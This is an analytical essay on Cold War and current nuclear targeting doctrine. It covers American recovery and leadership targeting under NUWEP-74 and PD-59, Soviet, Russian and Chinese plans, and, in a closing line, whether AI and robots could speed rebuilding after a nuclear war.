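Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, questioned this in September 1980. He had not seen PD-59, because Brzezinski had kept the department out of the drafting. Shulman thought American officials might be giving Soviet military writings too much weight, since a Soviet official could easily conclude from American military writings that Americans held the same beliefs. He also asked whether imitating a Soviet concept of victory, if there was one, might make the problem worse.

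Later evidence supports Shulman. According to post-Cold War studies cited by the National Security Archive, the Soviet military leadership had no working definition of victory, believed neither side could win, and had little real confidence that the country could survive. If those studies are right, PD-59 was meant to remove a hope that Soviet commanders did not have. A cautious American official in 1980 might still have wanted to make sure they had none, but Shulman argued that this precaution could make Soviet leaders feel more vulnerable in a crisis.

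The claim about Soviet values had weaker support. Sloss's team wrote that it was not sure what deterred the Soviets, and said only that they "appear to consider" their control apparatus and military power highly valuable. Brzezinski and Vance had given a different answer in April 1979. The civil defense evidence is also ambiguous. The team treated Soviet shelters and evacuation plans as signs that the Soviets intended to fight and win, but a government that plans to save its workers presumably also cares about what they will do after the war. In any case, an army meant to dominate the postwar world would need an economy to support it.

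The third premise, about prediction, is the best supported. By 1978 researchers had known for years that their models could not forecast recovery with any precision. But this counted more against the planners' objective than against recovery targeting as a deterrent. A Soviet leader did not need a forecast to fear that his country would never be a great power again, and he could not be confident of a quick recovery. The team did not doubt that the attacks would cut GNP sharply.

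The effects of attacking military targets were not very predictable either. The same review expected low damage against Soviet missile silos and warned about the empty barracks. Attacks on the command system also posed problems, including who would be left to end the war. So even if the first three premises were true, the conclusion would require comparing an uncertain attack on recovery with an uncertain attack on forces and control, and nobody had made that comparison.

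A better argument for the change was that the United States should threaten Soviet industry but not attack it early in a war. This argument did not depend on knowing what Soviet leaders believed. As the planners of 1974 had recognized when they held cities hostage, an early attack on Soviet industry would give Moscow little reason to spare American industry. The United States would usually lose little by waiting to attack factories, but military forces move, and an attack on them that comes too late is useless.

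That argument assumes that a nuclear war might stay limited for some time. Odom thought it could. He expected leaders who realized how few weapons they had to avoid wasting them on nonmilitary targets, so that "days and weeks" would pass in searching for worthwhile ones. Brown doubted it would. If the war quickly became an all-out exchange, both kinds of target would be hit within hours and the order would hardly matter. If it went on as long as Odom imagined, more of the recovery industry would become war-supporting industry, as with Corland's steelworks.

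The administration also had political reasons for issuing a directive. According to a White House memorandum written while the directive was in draft, and published by the Office of the Historian, Brown could refer to the directive in statements meant to complicate Soviet planning. He could also use it to show allies that the United States would not be paralyzed between "cataclysmic options and capitulation." These purposes depended more on what other governments heard about the policy than on how well the new target categories would work in a war.

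### What stayed in the plan

The United States continued to threaten Soviet industry after the change. A month before Carter signed PD-59, Brown told NATO allies about a survivable force that could strike "a broader set of industrial and economic targets." PD-59 also required the United States to keep enough weapons for urban and industrial targets after using others against military forces, and called for a larger reserve within two years.

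Brown approved a new NUWEP on October 24, 1980, to replace Schlesinger's. It grouped similar targets into "building blocks" that a president could order attacked separately or in combination. This would make it easier to leave general industry out of an attack. Reviewers removed all the language on target categories before releasing the document, so outsiders cannot see whether Brown kept a 70 percent criterion or anything like it.

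Ronald Reagan replaced PD-59 with NSDD-13 in October 1981. That directive shaped NUWEP-82, which replaced Brown's guidance. Odom, who was one of the White House officials behind PD-59 and so not a neutral judge, later wrote that NSDD-13 carried over the general thrust of PD-59 "with less comprehension of what was needed," and that the government did little of consequence to pursue it.

The target categories in NSDD-13 included "the industrial/economic base of the Soviet Union (and its allies)," and the president could withhold attacks on it to encourage Moscow to stop fighting. This category is much broader than factories that immediately support military operations. It would include most of what a country needs to rebuild, whether or not officials still described the purpose of attacking it as preventing recovery.

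Payne and Costlow argue that all later administrations, Republican and Democratic, accepted the direction Nixon's directive set. This reasonably describes the search for flexible options and the aim of threatening what an adversary's leaders value. It fits recovery targeting less well, since Carter removed recovery from the declared aim and kept only the ability to attack the same industry.

### Current guidance and war-supporting industry

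The detailed American guidance is still secret. In *Two Myths about Counterforce*, a 2023 article in War on the Rocks, James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pieces together what is public. The most recent war plan that the government had even partly declassified by then dated from 2009. Its four target categories were military forces, infrastructure for weapons of mass destruction, military and national leadership, and "war supporting infrastructure." Recovery was not a separate category. Acton presumes that war-supporting industry includes plants producing energy, oil, metals and munitions, and perhaps ports, so it probably overlaps heavily with the recovery targets of 1974.

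The public rules about civilians are stricter than they were in the Cold War. According to Acton, the United States first publicly committed in 2013 to following the law of armed conflict in its nuclear targeting. The employment strategy reports of 2013 and 2020 and the Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 all rule out intentionally targeting civilian populations, but they leave open attacking a military target in a city if commanders judge the military benefit large enough to justify the harm. Acton's article predates the Biden administration's 2024 employment guidance.

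Acton thinks that attacks on an entire "industrial/economic base," like those NSDD-13 provided for, would be illegal by current American standards. If so, preventing recovery has become harder to defend as an aim. A government lawyer could justify bombing a refinery to stop tanks, but would have more trouble justifying the same attack as a way to keep a country poor for thirty years after the war.

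China's nuclear buildup has revived the argument over what to target. In 2023, a commission chartered by Congress recommended that the United States threaten key parts of the Russian and Chinese leadership, the security services that keep it in power, nuclear and conventional forces, and war-supporting industry. Acton and two colleagues would not target the leadership, the nuclear forces or their command systems. Acton would still target conventional forces and war-supporting industry, which he believes are probably in the war plans already.

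His main reason is that enough Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons would survive any American strike to make meaningful damage limitation impossible. He argues that threatening those weapons adds nothing to deterrence but could tempt Russia or China to use them early in a conventional war for fear of losing them. It also encourages an arms race, since each new Chinese missile gives the United States a reason to add a warhead.

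Keith Payne, John Harvey, Franklin Miller and Robert Soofer, all former officials, disagree. They argue that Moscow's leaders most value military power, political control and possibly their own lives, and that deterrence requires threatening these things. This is close to the Carter administration's second premise, with the leaders' lives added. They also cite decades of studies that found that striking military targets while avoiding cities would kill far fewer civilians than striking cities and population.

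Acton accepts that finding but considers it the wrong comparison. The studies leave out urban targets, such as headquarters and security services, that these critics say the United States must be able to hit. He estimates that a large attack including them could kill tens of millions of Russians and perhaps more than 100 million Chinese. He admits that his own policy might kill even more civilians in an all-out war, though a president could choose the targets to avoid this. He expects the policy to save lives overall by making such a war less likely.

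Another critic, Henry Sokolski, described the proposal as aiming at "value" or "infrastructure," in other words at cities. Acton points out that his policy would include small strikes that would kill few civilians, such as a low-yield weapon on an isolated factory. But he also says that a large attack on conventional forces and war-supporting industry would destroy Russia or China as a functioning state, and that leaders who survived it would lose their political power. Such an attack would threaten the leaders' political control without aiming at them directly, and its effects would be very close to those of the attack on recovery that American planners were designing in 1974.

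## Leadership and political control as recovery targets

After a nuclear attack, somebody has to decide whether farms or railways get the remaining fuel, which power station to repair first, and who guards the grain stores. A planner who wants to slow an enemy's recovery might therefore count ministers, party officials, police and their communications as recovery assets, along with steelworks. The argument seemed especially strong for the Soviet Union, where officials allocated fuel, materials and labor by order.

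The working group that reviewed nuclear policy for Nixon in 1973 accepted this reasoning. Its report, which the State Department later published, listed "the enemy regime and its control apparatus" among the targets critical to postwar power and recovery, along with the military forces that could keep order at home during the recovery.

### Three aims of attacking a government

An attack on an enemy's leadership can have at least three aims, which are easy to confuse because the same bunker or telephone exchange may matter to all of them.

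| Aim | Most useful targets | Best time to attack | How long the effect must last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the enemy's war effort | Top commanders and their links to the forces | Immediately | Until the fighting ends |
| Punish the regime | The leaders and whatever keeps them in power | Any time, since the threat has to work beforehand | Permanently |
| Prevent the state from reconstituting itself | Ministries, regional party offices, police and civil communications | Before new officials can take over | Years |

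An attack that achieves one aim may do little to achieve another. Killing a head of state and the general staff might interrupt orders to the army for a few days but leave the regional officials who would organize rebuilding unharmed. Destroying those officials' offices would not stop a missile crew that already had its orders. The threat of punishment deters leaders only while they are alive and have something left to lose, so it loses its effect once the punishment is carried out.

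### The provisions of 1974 and 1980

Schlesinger's second objective in NUWEP-74 was to attack political leaders and military command, to stop the enemy both from fighting and from exercising "internal political control." A separate passage in the Office of the Secretary of Defense text of the guidance connects this to recovery, listing the destruction of national political controls and of industry as ways to secure American power after the war.

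But Schlesinger also wanted the option of sparing the same leaders at first. One withhold covered the centers of government in Moscow and Beijing, and another covered the national military command and its communications. A third covered the sensors and communications that leaders would use to tell what kind of attack was under way. Leaders who could see that an American attack was limited, and could still reach their forces, might restrain them and negotiate.

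The president could use the first two withholds with either of the major attacks on military targets, but not with the versions that added recovery targets. Schlesinger also described eleven medium-sized attacks. In eight of them, planners had to leave out the government centers and the national military command. One of the other three targeted only China's civilian and military leadership and its communications. The list contained no equivalent attack on the Soviet leadership, perhaps because the Soviet Union had far more weapons left to retaliate with.

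Carter divided the targets differently in PD-59, as published by the Office of the Historian. He counted military command and communications as military targets, but grouped the "political control system" with general industry, among the targets a president could leave until later. But in another passage he listed political control targets with the military targets a president should be able to attack in sequence, so a president could attack the political leadership early or late.

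Carter did not explain what attacking political control was meant to achieve. It could have served any of the three aims. But the negotiated end to the war that he hoped for would require someone on the other side with the authority to agree to it.

### Regionalization and counterpower

When Brown sent Carter the targeting review in November 1978, he mentioned an "interesting idea" whose feasibility nobody had yet determined. The idea, which officials called "regionalizing," was that a retaliatory strike might isolate the Soviet Union's constituent parts from one another and so threaten Moscow's control over them.

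This is the purest version of the third aim. If Corland, the invented country, broke into three independent states, each might regain its prewar output within ten years, but Corland would never return as a great power. An attacker would not need to keep factories closed for decades if they reopened under governments independent of the old capital.

Carter's advisers discussed the idea on April 26, 1979. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* (1979), Brown said they had only the poorest insight into its political side. He didn't know whether the Soviet regions would "fly apart or rally round the flag." If the United States had spared some regions in the hope that they would break away, and they had stayed loyal, Moscow would have kept resources for continuing the war and recovering from it. News of the strategy might also have led Moscow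 to tighten its control over the provinces in peacetime.

Some arithmetic shows how confident a planner would need to be. Suppose an attack destroys 70 percent of the industry in any region it covers, and planners consider sparing a region with 20 percent of Soviet industry. If they attack the region, Moscow keeps 6 percentage points. If they spare it, Moscow keeps all 20 when the region stays loyal and none when it leaves. Sparing the region therefore reduces Moscow's expected industry only if

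20 × (1 − p) < 6

where p is the chance that the region breaks away. That means p must exceed 70 percent. The planners could use the warheads they saved somewhere else, which would lower the figure, but Brown's remarks suggest that nobody had anything like that confidence.

Brzezinski wanted to ask first how, in practice, an attack could do more damage to ethnic Russians and create fears that the Soviet Union would dissolve, and to leave the political effects for later. This seems backwards for a plan whose whole purpose was political. The plan makes more sense as a deterrent, since Soviet leaders might have feared a breakup even if American planners couldn't be sure of causing one. David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, suggested looking at Eastern European countries, which might break away from Soviet authority after strikes by shorter-range forces.

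Odom (1979), in *The Targeting Study*, had warned Brzezinski a month earlier against this way of choosing targets. He considered population a wasteful target and pointed out that targeting Russians did not necessarily kill Soviet military forces. He wanted a doctrine for attacking the enemy's command and communications to win battles rather than to break up a country, and he thought it would take several years to develop. A plan to do extra damage to one ethnic group would also have been hard to reconcile with the policy of not targeting civilians as such.

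Strategists outside government had a related idea called counterpower targeting, which meant attacking the means by which a regime exercises power. Colin Gray of the Hudson Institute was its best-known advocate, and the Defense Nuclear Agency sponsored his *Nuclear Strategy and National Style* (1981). Richelson (1980) was more skeptical in *The dilemmas of counterpower targeting*. He divided the political targets into the Soviet leadership, its lines of communication, and the people and facilities that carry out its orders. He found numerous dilemmas that cast doubt on whether the United States could attack these targets successfully and whether it should want to. He viewed attacks on conventional forces more favorably because the dilemmas there applied to only some of the targets.

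### Finding and reaching the leaders

Brown told the April meeting that the United States targeted Soviet leaders' peacetime locations and the bunkers it knew about. But the Soviets had many bunkers, and he could not be sure that American intelligence had found them all. Howard Stoertz, a senior intelligence officer, said that analysts kept discovering facilities, most of which had existed for some time. The Soviets were also paying more attention to mobile command posts, especially aircraft.

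Hitting the right bunker could kill Soviet leaders only if they were inside when the weapons arrived, as General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, pointed out. Suppose a warhead has a 60 percent chance of destroying a bunker and a particular leader has a 50 percent chance of being in it. The chance of killing that leader is 30 percent. If five people are in line to take command, each in a different place and each facing the same independent risk, the chance of killing all five is about one in 400. Jones therefore considered the way authority would pass down the Soviet chain of command a key issue.

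Communications might be easier to destroy than leaders. Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, thought the leadership and command systems of both countries would probably prove highly fragile, and Brown agreed. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* (1979) describes some evidence from the American side, a military briefing the day before the meeting in which analysts simulated a Soviet attack on the American command system. All the major parts failed quickly except two airborne networks run by or for the bomber and missile forces. Secretary of State Vance questioned some of the assumptions, including the expected loss of the helicopter meant to evacuate the president.

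Nobody had analyzed the Soviet system in equal detail. The officials expected it to hold up better because the Soviets had geographical advantages and had done more to harden and back up their communications. The simulated attack was also designed to disrupt American retaliation, so its effects needed to last only long enough to do that. An attack on recovery would have to stop people for years from repairing telephone lines or setting up new offices.

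Leadership targets are easier to find when the aim is to hinder recovery, because ministries and regional party offices don't move. But officials can leave these buildings, and survivors could meet somewhere else, such as a school. Many of the buildings are also in cities. Brown's review found that the planned attack on political leadership would do substantial harm to the surrounding population if people had not sheltered or evacuated.

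### What a country loses with its leaders

If leaders and their communications were destroyed, recovery would certainly suffer at first. Analysts who studied attacks on refineries in 1979 expected Soviet officials to keep farms working by rationing fuel and sending factory workers into the fields. Without officials to do this, the same loss of fuel could cause far more hunger. But whether recovery would stop depends on how soon someone else could take over.

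Suppose Corland can produce 30 units of output a year after the attack and, by investing its whole surplus well, can regain its prewar 100 in under seven years. If the loss of its administration permanently doubles the investment needed for each extra unit of output, recovery takes about twelve years. If new officials restore the old efficiency after two years, recovery takes about seven and a half years, less than a year longer than if the administration had survived.

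The same interruption could be disastrous for the weaker Corland that has only three years to become viable before its stocks run out. If two years pass before anyone organizes repairs, only one is left. So an attack on the government is most damaging when the economy is already close to collapse, which is also when planners know least about how much more damage would make it collapse.

Germany lost its entire national government in 1945, and the western part recovered strongly. But the occupying armies kept order and provided a government, and it is hard to say who would do that after a large nuclear war. Hill's conclusion that recovery should rely less on central administration is another reason to doubt the value of targeting leadership. If Soviet planners were as bad at running an economy as many Western economists believed, the country might eventually have done better without them.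 In the first winter after an attack, though, an inefficient rationing system would probably have been much better than none.

### Who takes over

The case for removing a regime is stronger if its successors would be weaker, more cautious or more willing to accept a settlement, but nobody at the April meeting argued that they would be. The people most likely to survive and be able to give orders might be military commanders away from the capital. Some might want to end the war to save what remained. Others might want revenge, or might know so little about what was happening that they kept following their last instructions.

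The 1973 group had seen part of this problem, so it also wanted to destroy forces that could control the country afterward. But Sloss's team expected those attacks to hit half-empty barracks. If they did, the plan might have killed the politicians and left the generals in charge of a largely intact army.

Regionalization could have produced several successors at once. The Soviet Union did split into its republics in 1991, which suggests that Brzezinski was right to think its unity was fragile. But it split in peacetime, so the breakup doesn't answer Brown's question about whether the regions would have rallied around Moscow under attack. The breakup also left Soviet nuclear weapons in four countries. Russia got the weapons back from the other three within about five years, through negotiations that would have been much harder during a nuclear war.

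### Who would be left to end the war

When newspapers reported on PD-59 in August 1980, Jeremy Stone, director of the Federation of American Scientists, asked who would remain "to turn off the war" if American weapons had destroyed the Soviet command centers. The National Security Archive (2012) quotes his question and his warning that the policy would create pressure to fire on warning of an attack.

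Aaron had raised much the same problem in private more than a year before. He asked whether it would be wise to destroy Moscow's ability to withhold and control its forces from the center. Brown replied that it depended on the scenario, and that if the Soviets had kept a large reserve after their first attack, an American strike on their command system could make them use it less efficiently. Aaron answered that the value of this depended on whether the reserve would fire automatically once the top leaders were gone. If it would, the strike would remove the only people who could stop the attack.

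State Department officials also worried about the threat's effects before a war began. Shulman wrote that the reported emphasis on leadership and command targets could "only increase Soviet perceptions of vulnerability" and bring "further instability in the strategic balance." A leader who expects to die in the first half hour has reasons to fire early or to let subordinates fire without him, and both make an accidental war more likely.

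American officials had reacted to their own vulnerability in a similar way. In PD-59, Carter called for plans that would let a president launch vulnerable land-based missiles on warning, although he said the United States would not rely on doing so. A month earlier, in *Presidential Directive/NSC–58* (Office of the Historian, 1980), he had called it essential that the presidency be able to survive a nuclear attack, and he had little reason to think Soviet leaders cared less about surviving one.

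There were two main replies to these objections. One was that the president could withhold the attack on political leaders, an option both Schlesinger and Carter had provided for. The other came from Walter Slocombe, a Pentagon official, who said planners could distinguish military command systems from the national political leadership. The United States might then disrupt Soviet military operations while leaving someone in Moscow to negotiate with. That would work only if the surviving politicians could still give orders to the forces, and an attack on military command would probably cut many of the links they needed.

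Withholding strikes on the leadership works well if the aim is to prevent recovery, because a ministry is still worth destroying weeks into a war, but poorly if the aim is to stop the war effort. Brown told the same April meeting that a successful attack on the Soviet leadership appeared to require very early strikes. A president who waited would keep a negotiating partner but probably lose track of the target. Withholding also does little about Shulman's fear, since Soviet leaders could not know in advance whether an American president would spare them.

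The 1973 group had warned that its plan for keeping a war limited might fail if the enemy lacked "the means to pause and reconsider." An attack on the enemy's leadership could destroy those means. The problem would continue after the main attack because the United States planned to keep a reserve force for "coercion after the war," which would require an enemy government able to understand a demand and carry it out.

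## Soviet, Russian and Chinese plans against an enemy's economy

There is little evidence that Soviet planners ever adopted the American aim of slowing an enemy's recovery. They planned to destroy American cities and industry on a scale that would have made rebuilding extremely hard. But the best-placed officer who later described the target lists talked about how much damage the weapons would do and said hardly anything about how long Americans would take to recover.

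The war plans are still secret, and the other evidence varies in quality. Soviet officers published books on strategy, knowing that foreigners would read them, and American analysts drew conclusions about targets from those books and from Soviet weapons. A few internal documents also reached the West. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) compares American assessments with what retired Soviet officers and officials told Hines from 1990 onward.

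### Published doctrine and American readings of it

The best-known Soviet book on nuclear war is *Military Strategy*, which a group of officers under Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky published in 1962. It describes nearly simultaneous missile strikes on the enemy's nuclear weapons, armed forces, military economy, and centers of government and command. The attack on the economy was meant to destroy war potential, the capacity to produce and move what a country's forces need. The book shows which kinds of target Soviet officers thought important, but not how many weapons they would have used on each.

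William Lee, an American specialist on Soviet forces, concluded in the 1980s that Soviet planners chose targets selectively. He thought they put military forces and command first, picked the industry that mattered most to the war, and tried to avoid destroying cities needlessly. If he was right, Soviet plans were more like PD-59 than NUWEP-74.

Lectures from the Soviet General Staff's academy support part of this. An Afghan colonel who attended the academy from 1973 to 1975 copied them, largely word for word, and passed the copies to the US government in 1981. Hines is confident that they are authentic. The lecturers listed missile silos, airfields, command centers and naval bases as targets for a preemptive strike. An enemy would need these to retaliate, so destroying them would limit damage to the Soviet Union.

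### What Soviet officers said afterwards

General Andrian Danilevich gave a much less restrained account. He had served on the General Staff from 1964 to 1990 and led the team that wrote its top-secret reference work on strategy. In the early 1960s, he told Hines, the Soviet Union had only 200 to 250 missiles that could reach the United States. They were likely to miss by 2 or 3 kilometers, but some carried warheads of 8 or 10 megatons. Planners aimed them at the largest cities and expected to incidentally hit many airfields, communications centers and arms plants in or near them.

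About 80 percent of the warheads would have exploded at ground level, which increases fallout. Soviet tests in the mid-1960s showed that ground bursts were also much better at disabling missile silos. But Danilevich said that planners chose them for both military and nonmilitary targets because "the important thing was the contamination that followed." The planners expected the fallout to kill most or all of the American population.

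In the 1970s the Soviet Union began to put several warheads on each missile, and its total number of warheads grew eight to ten times. Planners could then target towns of 50,000 people, and later towns of 10,000. They could also prepare different attacks for different circumstances.

| Attack | Main targets, according to Danilevich | Type of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960s, any attack | Largest cities, with military sites hit incidentally | About 80 percent at ground level |
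| From about 1973–75, Soviet preemption | Missiles, airfields, control centers and naval bases, with some warheads for cities | Fewer at ground level, and none by about 1980 |
| From about 1973–75, Soviet retaliation | Cities, including less important ones | The same |

Soviet crews retaliating against an American missile launch would retarget weapons from silos to cities, because the silos would already be empty. By the mid-1970s they could do this within minutes.

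Lee's description therefore fits the preemptive attack fairly well but conflicts with Danilevich's account of retaliation, in which Soviet forces would have struck towns in descending order of population without trying to limit damage to cities. It also conflicts with the earlier plans to contaminate the whole country. The Soviet Union had stopped planning ground bursts by the time Lee was writing, however, so he was partly right about the plans of his time.

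The witnesses also disagreed with one another. Vitalii Tsygichko, who had modeled nuclear war for Soviet military intelligence, said a retaliatory strike would be aimed at soft military targets and infrastructure, including transport networks and fuel supply lines. This is the closest any witness came to describing an attack on bottlenecks. Such a strike would have slowed both rebuilding and troop movements, whichever the planners intended.

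When Hines asked Danilevich whether retaliation was aimed at American missile silos or only at soft military targets and economic infrastructure, the general answered "Yes." He was more specific when Hines reminded him of his earlier remarks about cities. He also gave conflicting accounts of striking first. He said in one interview that planners had prepared a first strike after 1972 because whoever struck first would win, but in another that the General Staff had never given any practical thought to a first strike.

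Hines warns that memory is selective and that officers may protect their old institutions. He asked different people the same questions where he could, and found that they agreed more on large matters than on details. Danilevich had more reason to hide a plan to kill most Americans than to invent one, so his account of city targeting deserves some weight, though it is one man's recollection of a plan that nobody outside Russia can check.

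### War potential, cities and recovery

Danilevich said that the Soviet Union targeted cities further down its list as it acquired more warheads, a cruder method than looking for bottlenecks that would delay recovery. Schlesinger's rule that planners put at least one weapon on industry in each leading urban area would have produced a similar pattern, but his guidance also stated the attack's purpose and a percentage of industry to damage.

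The Soviet General Staff apparently had no equivalent goal against which to judge its plans. According to Tsygichko, its planners had no working definition of victory and concentrated on how much destruction they could inflict. This makes sense for deterrence, which only requires the threatened destruction to be terrible, but it gives planners no basis for deciding whether to aim the next warhead at a refinery or at another town.

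Doubts about Soviet command and communications made it even harder to choose targets carefully. Aleksei Kalashnikov, a missile testing official, calculated that the Soviet Union could launch only 2 percent of its missiles after a full-scale American attack. The missile force's research institute estimated 10 percent. Danilevich said the country eventually had about 12,000 strategic warheads. If warheads survived in the same proportion as missiles, between 240 and 1,200 would have been left for retaliation, and nobody could have known beforehand which ones.

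Danilevich came closest to speaking of recovery when he said that, by the 1980s, the General Staff had concluded that even a tenth of either side's forces could destroy "all elements of the viability of a state." This resembles the American researchers' idea of viability, but Danilevich was explaining why nobody could safely strike first, not presenting a standard for choosing targets.

In a December 1976 estimate that Hines quotes, the State Department's intelligence bureau refused to say that Moscow planned to win a nuclear war and dominate the world afterwards, and the testimony supports the bureau. Many American officials believed that Moscow did plan this, in which case it should have cared a great deal about how its recovery would compare with its enemy's.

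On this evidence, the Soviet objective was to destroy American forces and war potential in a first strike and American society in a retaliatory one. Slower recovery would have been a consequence of either strike, and a retaliatory strike on cities would have slowed it greatly. Soviet policy differed from American policy in 1974 mainly in its stated purpose.

### Soviet plans for the Soviet economy

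Soviet leaders prepared for the aftermath at home. Tsygichko described special stocks of food and other supplies, along with shelters and infrastructure that might let people start a new life after a nuclear exchange. Planners hoped that at least some "pockets" of civilization would survive, a much more modest hope than the two-to-four-year recovery that Boeing's Thomas Jones had attributed to the Soviet Union.

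In 1972, the General Staff presented Leonid Brezhnev and other leaders with the results of a simulated American first strike that killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85 percent of the country's industrial capacity. During the same exercise, Brezhnev had to press a button that launched missiles with dummy warheads. Danilevich, standing nearby, recalled that Brezhnev's hand trembled and that he asked several times whether this was definitely an exercise.

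The General Staff never circulated the study because its leaders thought it would damage morale. In later models, analysts assumed that more warheads would fail or miss and that fewer would explode at ground level, which reduced the predicted destruction to a more acceptable level. Danilevich said officials continued to believe survival was possible until the early 1980s. Anyone using the later figures to plan for recovery would have assumed less economic damage than the General Staff had reason to expect.

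Accounts of how Soviet leaders would have rebuilt after a nuclear war are mostly American guesswork. *Executive Summary* (Earle, Hunter and colleagues, 1978) describes a two-day game that SRI International ran in June 1978 for the Pentagon's advanced research agency. American specialists played Brezhnev, the head of the KGB and five other leaders at a meeting of the Soviet Council of Defense, set three months after a nuclear war. They had to consider two recovery plans. One gave priority to rebuilding military power quickly, and the other spread resources more evenly among industry, living standards and defense.

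The organizers assumed that the war had destroyed about a quarter of the country's capital and killed 15 percent of its people. They also assumed that civil defense had worked, food was not a serious problem, and the Communist Party was still in control. If output fell in proportion to capital and then grew by 10 percent a year, the country in the game would regain its prewar output in about three years. With only 15 percent of its industry left, as in the General Staff's simulation, it would need about twenty years, provided its economy did not collapse first.

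The players never chose between the plans. Each argued for his own organization's needs while admitting that the country also needed long-term reconstruction. They expected the first planning period to last about eighteen months instead of the usual five years, and thought that the first harvest might matter more than most analysts had recognized. They also expected officials to restore the institutions they already knew. Some of their other conclusions were more specific:

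- Workers could keep up a week of 60 to 65 hours at most, and the most important ones would probably need material rewards.
- Moscow would run captured West European factories where they stood, having learned from its experience of dismantling plants after 1945.
- It would seize food, medical supplies, trucks and communications equipment, and might take oil fields in Iran or Iraq.
- Eastern Europe might contribute more to recovery than Western Europe, especially if the war had damaged it only lightly.

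The list suggests that an American attack confined to Soviet territory could have missed much of the Soviet recovery base. This is consistent with Schlesinger's reason for attacking conventional forces, which was to stop the enemy from taking resources abroad. But the players were professors and analysts who knew the peacetime Soviet system well, and Earle and colleagues acknowledge that the game did not adequately reproduce the trauma of a nuclear war. The game is better evidence of what Americans expected than of what Soviet officials had planned.

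The players gave rearmament more weight when they were unsure that the war had ended or saw signs that the United States was still willing to use its strategic weapons. An American president might therefore have slowed Soviet recovery just by keeping a credible reserve force, because Moscow would have diverted steel and labor from rebuilding its economy to rebuilding its forces. But that diversion would also have produced a better-armed enemy sooner, contrary to the aim of NUWEP-74.

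### The Soviet reaction to PD-59

American officials leaked the essentials of PD-59 on purpose so that Soviet leaders would know American missiles threatened their personal power, the Soviet state and their hold on Eastern Europe. According to Hines, the Soviets instead saw a deliberate policy of killing their leaders in a surprise first strike. New American missiles in Europe made this more believable in the early 1980s. Danilevich put the Pershing II's flight time to vital Soviet regions at six minutes. Officers who remembered the German surprise attack of June 1941 were unlikely to assume that American intentions were benign.

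This is roughly the reaction that Marshall Shulman of the State Department had feared. But Soviet worries about decapitation predated PD-59. In the mid-1960s, designers had started work on rockets that would fly over the missile fields and transmit launch orders if ordinary communications failed. Another project, called the Dead Hand, would have launched those rockets automatically once leaders had switched it on and its sensors had detected nuclear explosions. Two officials told Hines the Dead Hand was in service, but Danilevich and one of its designers said the leadership had rejected it as too dangerous or had never completed it.

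Danilevich also said that the General Staff did not really believe the United States would attack, although there were frightening moments. This is hard to reconcile with other officers' insistence that American forces were preparing for a first strike. Perhaps Soviet officers thought an attack was unlikely in any given year but believed American weapons were designed for one. If so, PD-59 would have strengthened their belief about the weapons without much changing how likely they thought an attack was.

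Soviet officers had reacted just as badly to earlier talk of limited nuclear war. Danilevich called Schlesinger's and Brown's statements provocations, arguing that a war confined to Europe would devastate Soviet territory and spare the United States. Moscow continued to threaten an all-out response to any nuclear attack, but in the late 1970s the General Staff privately began to study limited exchanges, in which the Soviet response might match, exceed or fall short of the American strike. The targets were mainly troops, airfields, control centers and missile fields, so attacking the enemy's economy remained part of all-out war.

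### Russia and the Poseidon slide

Russia's public nuclear doctrine, which President Vladimir Putin revised in November 2024, commits Russia to inflicting unacceptable damage on an aggressor but does not specify what that damage would be. The critically important state and military sites it mentions are Russia's own, and Russia could use nuclear weapons if an attack on them threatened its ability to retaliate.

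Russian military writers use similar language about an enemy's "critically important" facilities, which may be economic as well as military. Many have in mind a limited number of strikes, often with conventional weapons, that would frighten the enemy into ending a war. A power station could be a good target for that purpose even if engineers could repair it within months, because the effect on postwar recovery is secondary.

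The strongest evidence of an aim to prevent recovery comes from Russian television. In November 2015, state channels showed an officer at a meeting with Putin looking at a slide about a nuclear-powered torpedo called Status-6, later renamed Poseidon. The slide gave the torpedo's purpose as destroying important economic facilities on an enemy's coast and contaminating wide areas so that they would be unusable for military, economic or other activity for a long time. This goes further than anything in Danilevich's account because it makes long-lasting economic loss part of the weapon's purpose.

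The Kremlin said the cameras had shown secret material by accident, but many observers suspected a deliberate leak to impress the United States. Either way, the slide described a proposed weapon, not instructions to war planners. Hines found that Soviet weapons makers had often dominated decisions about what to build, and designers have an incentive to make a new weapon sound decisive. When Putin presented the torpedo publicly in 2018, he listed a wider range of targets, including aircraft carrier groups, coastal fortifications and infrastructure.

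It is also uncertain how much coast the torpedo could contaminate, and for how long, because that would depend on its warhead and on wind and water. Soviet planners had reduced their reliance on ground bursts partly because fallout did not go where they had predicted. The slide can reasonably be read as stating an aim of denying economic recovery with this one weapon, but the rest of Russia's plans may not share that aim.

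Russia has enough warheads to attack an economy in many ways. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that in early 2025 it had about 4,300 in its military stockpile, some 1,700 of them deployed on long-range missiles or at bomber bases. The treaty that limited deployed weapons expired in February 2026, so the number deployed could change quickly. If 1,700 warheads were each aimed at a separate target, with a 60 percent chance of doing the required damage, they would destroy about 1,000 targets on average. Russia would use many of these warheads against military targets, particularly in a first strike.

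### China

Much less is known about China. Its government says it would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, and it does not publish a target list or a standard of damage. Chinese military textbooks from around 2000 describe a nuclear counterattack as a way to shake the enemy's will, disrupt its command and reduce its war potential. Reducing war potential could justify attacks on industry, but this aim is closer to Sokolovsky's than to Schlesinger's.

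The Pentagon describes a different emphasis in its recent annual reports on Chinese forces. It judges that China would probably choose nuclear targets to stop escalation and return the war to a conventional level, while keeping enough weapons to deter further attacks. A large strike on American industry early in a war would make it harder to stop escalation. But these are American inferences, and similar inferences about Soviet intentions proved unreliable.

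For decades, China's small arsenal limited its choice of targets. The Federation of American Scientists estimated China's stockpile at about 600 warheads in early 2025, and the Pentagon expects it to exceed 1,000 by 2030. If an American first strike left 200 of the 600, and four fifths of those reached their targets, China could hit 160 places. That is fewer than Soviet planners hoped to hit in the early 1960s, when they chose the largest cities because they had so few missiles.

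Even a small force of 160 warheads could do lasting damage if China instead aimed them at a few bottleneck industries, as the 1979 study of attacks on refineries suggests. It is not publicly known whether Chinese planners have considered this.

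## Whether fast rebuilding with AI and robots would limit the damage of retaliation

Cold War planners targeted economies that only people could rebuild. If robots could do most of the rebuilding and also build more robots, a country might make up its losses in a few years instead of a few decades. Rebuilding this quickly would be recovery-based damage limitation, which reduces the lasting damage from an attack without stopping any warheads.

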